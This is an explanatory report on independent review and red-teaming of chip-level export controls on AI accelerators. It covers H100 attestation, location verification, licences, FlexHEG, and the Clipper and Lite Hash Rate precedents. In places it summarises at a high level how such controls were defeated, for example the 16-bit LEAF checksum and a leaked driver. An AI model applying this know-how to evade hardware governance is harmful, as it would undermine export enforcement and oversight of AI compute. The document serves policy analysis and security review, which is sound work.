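# Independent review and red-teaming of chip-level controls on AI hardware

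## What are chip-level controls on AI hardware, and what does it mean to review one?

A chip-level control is a feature of a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that verifies or limits where or how people use the chip. Policy papers also call these controls "hardware-enabled mechanisms" or "on-chip governance mechanisms". Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's internal controllers, and it normally carries the maker's digital signature. The chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, that data centres use by the thousand to train and run AI models.

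Most of the demand for chip-level controls comes from export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has little idea where chips go once they leave the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, let inspectors see them in a local data centre, and then shipped them to China. Such smuggling would be harder if chips could show their location or stopped working without a valid licence. The Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term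 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). December's defence bill would require businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Some researchers also want to use chip-level controls to let rival states check each other's AI development without opening their data centres to inspectors.

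All of this depends on the control working as its maker describes. Independent review is a security examination by people the chip maker neither employs nor controls. They would first examine a function that nearly every control needs, which is a way to prove what a chip is.

### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and software that the chip signs with a key of its own. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The steps run roughly like this:

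1. During manufacture Nvidia burns a secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different one and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that this key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the chip starts up, it mixes the fused secret with measurements of its own firmware to produce a further key, the attestation key. (A measurement here is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes.) The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
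3. A verifier, meaning software that acts for whoever wants to check the chip, collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It checks each signature and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. For the root it uses its own stored copy, so that a compromised driver cannot slip in a false one.
4. The verifier then fetches a report, which the chip has signed with the attestation key and which holds 64 records of hashes covering firmware and settings. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the report also includes a nonce, a number that the verifier uses only once, so an old report cannot pass as a new one.
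5. Last, the verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver version. One mismatch and the chip fails.

A pass means that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia recognises. It does not show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing.

Nvidia is also involved in every step, since it burns the key, issues the certificates, runs the revocation server and publishes the reference values. The root of trust is the small part of a chip whose correctness every other security claim depends on, and an outsider cannot see much of it on an H100. Outside reviewers also start with little documentation. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the chip's internal processors produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia conference talk names one and Nvidia's patents name another. They thought this made no difference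 to security, since both processors sit inside the trusted boundary.

Nvidia built this machinery for confidential computing, a service for cloud customers who do not want the cloud operator to read their data. The customer's work runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects code and data from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the host system never holds, and how attestation lets the customer check the set-up remotely before trusting it. Controls for export enforcement would reuse these parts for a purpose that Nvidia did not have in mind.

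### The main controls, and how far along they are

**Location verification** combines attestation with timing to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light travels about a third slower. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the delay may come from the network.

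This mechanism is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They acknowledge that determined smugglers can evade it and that it provides no information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. They still rate its effectiveness as high, and they generally consider a mechanism worth having if it makes evasion more expensive.

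Location verification is the only control on this list already in use, at least in a voluntary form. Engineers had already prototyped a rudimentary version on the H100 when Nvidia announced, on 30 November 2026, that its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will become compulsory for specialist AI cloud providers outside the US. The service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. Yet *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from May, states that delay-based location verification does not exist on current hardware. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as location verification. The paper's claim concerns a check that the manufacturer builds in, whereas Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs. According to Nvidia's product description, the service also shows location only as "compute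 zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same site, and limits attestation to the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H100.

**Operating licences** go further because they can stop the chip from working. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches a design in which a hardened security module on the chip checks for a licence key, which the maker or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip from operating if the key is out of date. CNAS's later working paper describes an offline variant, in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes and then slows down or switches off. Some chip firms already sell licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely, but licensing the operation of an entire AI chip is only a proposal. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that modified firmware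 might add a simple version to existing accelerators, though the chip designers would have to help because the hardware accepts only correctly signed firmware.

**Compute reporting** would have the chip count the work it does. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, and regulators currently rely on the developers' own figures. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but engineers added them for debugging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates them the weakest of the available options against an adversary. A more robust design would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would count down a usage allowance and check for a valid licence. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together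 they would take up under 1% of an H100.

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for readiness. Ansari rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Enforcement built into the hardware, which includes operating licences, was also among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

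**FlexHEG**, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious proposal and would let one device support all the others. An early version, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), proposed a mechanism that nobody could defeat, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) then developed the idea for ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research.

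Petrie and colleagues' design puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can read it all. The processor could therefore sign a statement that a model took less than some amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If its firmware includes rules, it could also block work that breaks them. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set those rules, and the candidates range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secret keys, and it can also blow many microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor might also require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months,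 and block the chip until it gets one.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether the promise is about a chip's past or future use. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible traces of interference, is enough for checking what a chip has already done, provided that tampering with many devices would be noticed. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly will not worry about leaving traces. The device must therefore disable itself before the owner gets through.

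FlexHEG remains a proposal, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* was still discussing it as one in April 2026. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype of a related device, which measures a chip's power draw from outside. They hoped for large-scale deployment of FlexHEG by 2027, but they expected the most secure version, which is built into the accelerator, to take longer. They estimated that these accelerators would displace those without FlexHEG in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

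### The two claims under review

Whoever ships one of these controls is making two claims about it, and a review has to test both.

One question for a review is whether the control holds against someone trying to evade it. That question has no definite meaning without a threat model, which states which attackers the design is meant to withstand and what access and resources they have. The threat model of today's hardware is a poor fit for export controls. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential computing assumes that the attacker may control the host machine and tamper with traffic to the GPU. It does not cover attackers who open the chip package to probe its insides, and it does not guarantee that the system stays available. That is reasonable for a cloud service, where the customer at least wants the protection to work. Under an export control, the customer and the machine's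 operator may be the same smuggling ring, which may have the chip for years. CNAS noted in 2024 that commercial security features are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

People in the field also disagree about how strong these controls need to be. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, want defences against attackers potentially as capable as states. Ansari considers absolute tamper-proofing the wrong standard and would accept tamper evidence of the sort the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on in nuclear inspections. Avellar and Grunewald would be content with raising the smuggler's costs. Laboratory tests cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the control is for.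 A reviewer's finding that a control "held" therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker.

The other claim is that the control does only what its maker states, so it doesn't spy on the user or contain a hidden way to shut the chip down. The usual cautionary example is the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in back door that let officials read private data. CNAS's working paper contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that restricts what software the device will run but gives priority to the customer's security and privacy. Petrie and Aarne split this requirement into three design goals for FlexHEG: no back doors for surveillance or control, no deliberate flaws that insiders could exploit, and a way for third parties to verify that the system is intact. Nvidia made a claim of this type about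 its current products in December 2025, when it stated that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

An operating licence is designed to let a named authority stop a chip remotely, so the presence of that power is not a flaw in itself. The reviewer has to establish whether anyone else can use it, and whether it can do anything more than the maker has declared. Petrie and colleagues were worried about this when they specified that FlexHEG's tamper response should be entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

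The two claims matter to different people. A government that relies on a control to keep chips out of China cares mostly about evasion, while a foreign buyer will care more about back doors. The claims can also require conflicting design choices. Petrie and Aarne observe that spreading a control deep through an accelerator may make it harder for an attacker to disable physically, but would also make it harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest keeping the guarantee processor in dedicated blocks of the chip, whose design the maker could then publish.

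### Kinds of review

Reviewing a control is different from checking whether chip owners follow the rules. Avellar and Grunewald discuss accredited auditors who would visit data centres and match serial numbers against export records, though BIS has no accreditation scheme for them yet. Even a perfect count of the chips in a data centre would not show whether the location check inside them is sound. Establishing that requires security testing, which takes several forms.

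| Kind of review | Who does it | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The maker's own staff | Faults to fix, usually before release |
| Certification | A laboratory that an official scheme recognises | Whether the product meets a published standard |
| Commissioned audit | An outside firm under contract, often to the maker | Flaws within an agreed scope and period |
| Red-teaming | A team inside or outside the company | Whether people acting as a real adversary would can defeat the control |
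| Bug bounty | Anyone who takes up a standing offer of payment | Individual flaws, with a reward for each valid report |
| Unsolicited academic research | Researchers who choose the target themselves | Findings worth publishing |

Forms of review differ a great deal in how much help the reviewer gets. When Cure53, a German security-testing firm, examined a secure enclave at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in 2026, the developers gave it remote access to the running system and shared a private chat channel with its testers. Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, had no such help with Nvidia's GPUs. They pieced together how the system works from patents, open-source driver code and their own measurements, then disclosed their findings privately to Nvidia's security team. Security reviewers call the two ends of this range white-box review, which uses the maker's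 internal design documents and source code, and black-box review, which is done without them.

The categories also overlap. A maker can commission a red team, for example, because red-teaming is a method and a commissioned audit is a contract. Governments can start reviews too. In January 2024, CNAS urged the US Department of Homeland Security to set up red-teaming and bug-bounty programmes for on-chip mechanisms. It suggested beginning with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of AI chips already on sale.

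As a working definition, a reviewer is unaffiliated if the chip maker neither employs nor controls them. This excludes internal testers and red teams on the maker's payroll, and normally includes academic researchers who choose their own targets. The definition is provisional because it also includes commissioned auditors, even if the maker pays for the audit, sets its scope and decides whether anyone else reads the report.

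## Why not rely on the chip maker's own assurance?

A chip maker knows its product better than any outsider does, and it has more engineers to test it with. The argument for bringing in outsiders anyway goes roughly like this:

1. The maker earns money from sales that the control may limit, so it has a reason to put up with a weak control.
2. The maker's testers work from the same specifications and assumptions as its designers, so they tend to miss the same things.
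3. A regulator, a foreign buyer and a rival government each need assurance from someone they trust, and on this subject none of them has much reason to trust the maker.
4. So somebody other than the maker has to examine the control.

Chip companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out. The Action Fund is campaigning for the bill, but it quotes the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, who said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling controlled H100s. Nobody knows the true scale of the smuggling. Mulligan (2025),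 in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports a CNAS estimate of 100,000 GPUs smuggled into China in a year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

Chip makers do sometimes have an interest in strong security, though. Cloud customers pay for confidential computing, so Nvidia has good commercial reasons to make that feature strong. But buyers get little from a location check and may dislike it. Transformer suggests that Nvidia fears losing overseas customers who distrust American chips. None of this shows that Nvidia has lied about its hardware, but its assurances should be given less weight on export controls than on features its customers want.

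Shared blind spots are harder to document, since companies rarely publish what their internal tests missed. The concern is that a tester who checks a product against its specification will pass it even if the specification rests on a false assumption. Two older controls, the Clipper chip and Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, provide some evidence for outside review, but it is mixed.

Even a completely honest maker with flawless testing would not remove the need for a trusted source. Nvidia ran into this problem in summer 2025.

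### The back-door dispute with China

In late July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sells in China. The regulator was concerned that the chip might contain features to track its location or shut it down, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. The suspicion was understandable, since the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May. A few days after the summons, a senior US official said there was discussion of "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

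Brodkin (2025) reports in *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch* that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a blog post on 5 August. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He also wrote that product security requires "rigorous internal testing, independent validation" and compliance with international standards. So Nvidia accepts the principle of outside review, but the post included no test results or design documents and did not name anyone outside the company who had validated the claim.

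If somebody found a working back door and others could reproduce it, that would disprove the chip maker's denial. Confirming the denial is much harder, because it covers every feature of a chip with tens of billions of transistors, along with firmware that outsiders mostly cannot read. A tester who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Reviewers with the design files and the firmware's source code could trace each route by which an outside message might reach a function that stops or slows the chip, and then check that the chips on sale match the files.

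Even an independent review would cover only the firmware the reviewers examined. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips accept, so in principle it could write a new version that disables them, although somebody would still have to install it. "No kill switch" therefore describes only the present product. A Chinese buyer may be more worried that the US government could order Nvidia to release such firmware next year, which no examination of today's chips can rule out.

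Who examines the chip also matters when the review finds no flaws, because readers then have to trust the examiner. People can check a reproducible flaw for themselves, so it hardly matters who found it. Beijing would probably discount a clean report from an American laboratory, and Nvidia would be reluctant to give its design files to a Chinese laboratory. A mixed team, or two teams working separately from the same files, might satisfy both sides, but neither government has offered to accept either arrangement.

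In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built the software behind Fleet Intelligence, which could indicate which country a chip is in. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia's servers could not write data back to the chip, and that the company planned to publish the source code for outside researchers to examine. Publishing it would let a suspicious customer check what the software collects and sends, but not the firmware and silicon underneath, which are what concern the Chinese regulator.

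### Whether a tracking mandate is feasible

Nvidia's critics in Washington have the opposite complaint. They think that the company could do more to track its chips than it admits.

On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, saying it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". By his account, the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm what Foster said, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*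 (2026).

That is weak evidence by itself, because it is one politician's recollection and he wants the bill to pass. But it fits with other evidence. Mulligan reported that Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that it would be technically feasible to develop a system that transmits "limited telemetry", including location. Two sources with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips. The recollection also fits with the software that Nvidia later built.

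The two accounts may not contradict each other, because "feasible" can mean different things. Getting a chip to answer a signed, timed challenge is feasible, since engineers have done it on the H100. That doesn't show that the check would work across hundreds of thousands of chips without raising too many false alarms, or that it would catch a smuggler who was trying to fool it. The bill also allows methods that need no new technology. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that passed committee in March, in which periodic on-site audits are one of about four options for the Commerce Department to choose from. Nvidia could truthfully say that it can comply with such a law while its trade association truthfully says that a particular on-chip mechanism is unproven.

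Claims that a control is feasible should be easier to settle than claims that a chip has no back door, because a working example proves feasibility. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Washington think tank IAPS judged a software-only scheme feasible and relatively cheap. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, compared methods and found timed signals more cost-effective than physical inspections, though they would keep a few inspections as a supplement. These studies and Avellar and Grunewald's cost estimate don't show how the system performs against an opponent. That would require a trial with chips at sites known only to the organisers, in which a separate team tries to defeat the system. The organisers would then publish how many chips the system placed correctly and how often it raised a false alarm.

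In July 2025 several industry trade bodies also called for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, according to Transformer. The Action Fund considers this a delaying tactic. It argues that the trade bodies want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first while opposing the deployment that would validate it. The complaint is partly fair, but a trial on a few thousand chips would provide evidence without global deployment. It would also test whether the technology is as ready as the Action Fund believes.

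The March text requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. If officials have only the industry's opinion of what is feasible, the companies will in effect set the limits of their own legal duty. An amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga drafted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the government make its own assessment and recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective.

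### The Clipper chip

Both Nvidia and its critics cite the Clipper chip, the US government's 1993 encryption chip. It is also a rare case of a government inviting outsiders to vouch for a chip the public distrusted.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary phone lines. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative that investigators could unlock. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to it and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

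The new chip encrypted calls with a secret cipher called Skipjack. With each call it also sent a 128-bit package, the Law Enforcement Access Field or LEAF, which had three parts:

- a 32-bit serial number identifying the chip;
- the 80-bit key for that call, which the chip had encrypted with another key unique to itself;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short value that let the receiving chip test whether the LEAF was valid.

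The chip then encrypted the whole package with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared. An agency with a wiretap would use the family key to read the serial number, then ask two escrow agencies for their shares of that chip's unique key. Combining the shares gave the unique key, which decrypted the key for the call. To stop people from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

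Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the Skipjack cipher. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency officially proposing the scheme, invited 11 outside experts to examine the cipher. The experts would need security clearances and would have to report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993).

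The other five reported on 28 July 1993, about five weeks after their first meeting. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) first considered how long it would take to try every possible key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES, the standard cipher of the day, were 56, so Skipjack had 2^24 times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack this way would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years. They also saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut.

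Brickell and colleagues based their confidence about shortcuts largely on the NSA's work. They acknowledged that an evaluation on the agency's scale would take many years, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, with programming help from NSA staff. Sobel (1993), writing for the campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, reported that NIST held no records prepared for the panel because all the work had taken place at the NSA. One of the five panel members, David Maher, worked for AT&T and was helping to put the chip into its phone device at the time.

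Even so, they seem to have been right about the cipher. Soon after the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptographers found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. That is a thin margin, but nobody has published a practical shortcut against the full cipher.

The larger problem was the review's scope. Brickell and colleagues wrote that the security of a call depended on the whole system, including the LEAF, the escrow agencies and the chip's resistance to reverse engineering. They looked into several of these parts but left their conclusions for a later report because some were still being designed. Before they finished, Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption product, had complained to Gomes about this narrow scope: "There are a million other places where you can do some funny business." When Denning later testified that Skipjack contained no "trapdoor", she was answering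 the question the government had asked her to study, which did not cover whether users could get around the LEAF.

The NSA had given Blaze sample cards carrying a sister chip with the same escrow functions and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. An article archived by EFF, a digital-rights group, describes him as an unpaid volunteer with no contract. He had a card, a reader and his own computer, and he never saw the classified design. In April 1994 he wrote that the 16-bit checksum was too short. It allowed only 65,536 values, too few to stop a determined user from getting a chip to accept a bogus LEAF. That user would still have Skipjack's strong encryption, but investigators would be locked out.

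Blaze sent the draft to his contacts at the NSA, who were "extremely good natured about it". The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Some AT&T executives could not understand why a company laboratory would publish such a paper, but Bell Labs managers defended him.

NIST replied on 2 June in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, stressing that the flaw did not weaken users' privacy. It quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a phone call, and argued that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose an easier way. It added that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user who took enough trouble could nullify the access feature.

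This reply supports a common objection to outside review, which is that insiders know more. The NSA had put dozens of people to work on breaking Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. If NIST's account is accurate, Blaze told the designers nothing new about the LEAF. That makes Clipper weaker evidence for shared blind spots than it first appears. But it is good evidence that insiders can know about a weakness, decide it is tolerable, and not tell the public, who in this case learned of it from a newspaper. A police force that was counting on the LEAF might have disagreed with that decision, but it could not judge the weakness without knowing about it.

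Blaze's finding probably did not cause Clipper to fail. He thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because the database of keys was such an attractive target and few people would pay for encryption hardware once software could do the job at almost no cost.

A review of a modern location check could repeat the panel's mistake. Experts could correctly conclude that the algorithm signing the chip's replies is sound, but BIS would still know nothing about the timing servers, the firmware that handles the challenge, or what the system does when a chip stops replying.

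### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has shipped a chip-level control that failed publicly. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that the company wanted to sell to gamers. The GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, included a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia later added the limiter to other cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. The hash rate is the number of guesses a miner's machine makes per second. Nvidia told reporters that users could not remove the limit by tampering with the driver, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware all authenticated one another.

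Within a month, Nvidia itself had accidentally provided a way around the limiter. A test driver it released in March still contained internal development code that turned the limiter off in some set-ups. Nvidia confirmed the mistake and withdrew the driver, but people already had copies and were sharing them.

Outsiders gradually defeated the later versions too. By August 2021 mining software was recovering around 70% of a card's full speed. Hackers who later broke into Nvidia's network demanded that it drop the limiter. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed, so miners needed only a shop-bought card and a download. Nvidia brought out revised versions, then abandoned the feature in late 2022, after Ethereum had stopped relying on mining.

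The accidental release matters for export controls because it shows that a chip maker can undermine its own restriction by mistake. The hardware accepted the faulty driver because it came from Nvidia. A signature shows who released a piece of software, but not whether they meant to release it. Nvidia also had no obvious reason to want the limiter to fail, since it was selling a separate line of products to miners. There is therefore a case for outside review even if the company's motives are trusted.

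A review before launch would probably have missed this failure if the reviewers had looked only at the design. They would also have had to ask how Nvidia keeps development code out of public releases, which depends more on the company's procedures than on the chip. The comparison with export controls is limited, because the limiter protected a sales strategy and Nvidia presumably spent only what that justified. A control on AI chips would deserve a much larger effort, but smugglers of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each would also try harder to defeat it than people mining cryptocurrency at home.

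The miners' success also weakens another objection to outside review, that publishing flaws helps evaders. Mining paid well enough that people looked for weaknesses in the limiter without waiting for an academic paper. A smuggling ring or a state would have stronger reasons to look and less reason to announce what it found, so a regulator who discourages public research may be the last to learn of a flaw. The objection still has force when a flaw is hard to find and impossible to fix, as a flaw in the silicon may be. Reviewers can reduce the harm by warning the maker privately and withholding details, and disclosure rules should set how long they wait.

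### How much of a control can be public

Companies and governments often give a simpler reason for keeping reviewers out, that the design has to stay secret. Cryptographers have distrusted this reason since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, set out his requirements for military ciphers. One was that a system should remain secure even if the enemy captures it and learns how it works, so that only the key needs to be secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes years, and the enemy will capture one sooner or later.

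Reviewers can test a control against Kerckhoffs's principle. If the maker says that outsiders would break the control once they saw the design, it is already weak. Skipjack passed this test, since Brickell and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the attacker knew the algorithm. The family key does worse because it was a single secret in every chip sold. Anyone who extracted it from one chip would have had it for all of them, and nobody could have changed it in chips already in use. The H100 is better in this respect because each chip has its own identity key.

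Kerckhoffs's principle has limits for physical devices. Kerckhoffs was thinking of an enemy who captures the machine while the key stays with its owner. But an export-controlled chip contains its key, and the person holding the chip may be the adversary. The key's safety then depends on how much time, skill and equipment extraction takes, and a detailed map of the chip would reduce all three. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is very small and difficult to remove. Mulligan adds that a motivated attacker with highly specialised tools may still try. Keeping the layout confidential makes the attack harder, which has some value as long as it isn't treated as the main defence.

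The government also kept Skipjack secret to stop other manufacturers from building devices that worked with Clipper phones but left out a proper LEAF. This is an exception to Kerckhoffs's principle, which is about protecting a system's users from outsiders, because the secrecy was meant to constrain the users themselves. The same exception could apply to a chip-level control. In Clipper's case the secrecy achieved little, because Blaze showed that users could get round the LEAF with a genuine chip and no knowledge of the algorithm.

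Trade secrets are a more ordinary worry. A GPU's design files are worth a great deal to competitors, so a company can reasonably guard them. The Skipjack review shows that outsiders can examine a secret design and report on it without revealing it. But the public had to take five people's word for the result, and the conditions may have put off some of the best candidates. Makers could reduce the problem by publishing whatever does not depend on secrecy, such as the protocol and the source code of the control's firmware, and showing the physical layout only to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The rest of the GPU, which holds most of the commercial value, could stay private if reviewers could confirm that it cannot interfere with the control.

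### When the control is itself the weakness

Some critics think the controls would make chips less secure however carefully anyone reviewed them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the US and its allies would use the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in the location feature might learn where sensitive government or military systems are. If the feature could also disable chips, the attacker might shut those systems down. Older chips could keep the flaw for years. Nvidia's blog post makes a similar argument and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

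The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Nvidia both cite Clipper as their precedent, but they describe its flaw slightly inaccurately. The Center writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", and Nvidia writes that it could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". Blaze found that users could block the government's access. He did not find a way for outsiders to gain access, and he stated in his paper that none of his methods would reveal the contents of encrypted traffic. Clipper does support the critics on another point, since a central database of everyone's keys would have been dangerous even if the checksum had worked.

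The Action Fund replies that a location check is nothing like Clipper, because it would run as software under the owner's control and use attestation functions that the chips already have. It says the check would place a chip to within about 50 miles and could not read the customer's data or slow the chip down. It also quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites a section of the Senate version that would require officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. These readings are compatible, because a bill can order a study of something for later without requiring it now.

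The size of the danger depends on the control. A location check adds a fairly small amount of code that answers messages from the network. That code could contain bugs, so the Action Fund's assurance that it would create no new hardware vulnerabilities covers only part of the risk. But a bug there would not necessarily let anyone stop the chip, whereas an operating licence has to include a way to stop it. Foster has said he will introduce a bill next year requiring licences for advanced GPUs. The Action Fund's reply relies on the absence of a kill switch, so it could not be used to defend that bill.

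This is the strongest objection, and it might justify not building some of these controls. But if Congress requires them anyway, they should still be reviewed. Nvidia would then have to assure its customers that an operating licence was safe, after telling them in 2025 that a hardwired kill switch is "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

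## What have outside researchers found in the hardware these controls depend on?

Operating licences and FlexHEG devices do not exist yet, so nobody has been able to attack one. But researchers have spent years studying the parts that engineers would probably use to build them, which are Nvidia's confidential-computing hardware and the server processors it works with. Most of this research was about protecting cloud customers rather than stopping smugglers, so its relevance to export controls ranges from very high to almost none.

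### Nvidia's security hardware from the outside

Gu and colleagues presented the fullest outside study at the MLSys machine-learning conference in 2026. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD processors. They assigned one H100 to a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the server's operator should not be able to look inside. They could not test several GPUs together because their system did not support confidential computing with more than one. The firmware is closed, and Nvidia's public documents show the GPU's security processors in diagrams without properly explaining what each one does.

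Gu and colleagues' analysis had three stages. The first, Blueprint, covered the chip's internal layout. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers, recorded which security processor each request went to, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. The second, Bootstrap, covered start-up, including attestation and the firewall that blocks the server's operator from accessing the GPU. The third, Bridge, covered whether data stays protected as it travels from the server's processor to the GPU over a connection the operator can watch.

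A register is a small storage slot through which software reads a chip's status or changes its settings. An administrator can normally reach many of a GPU's registers, but in protected mode a firewall should block access to most of them. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that tried to read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space in both modes, which took about 4.2 million reads each time. About 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value in normal mode, compared with only 1,042 in protected mode. Nearly all the other reads in protected mode returned zero, and an outsider can't tell whether a zero means a hidden register or no register at all.

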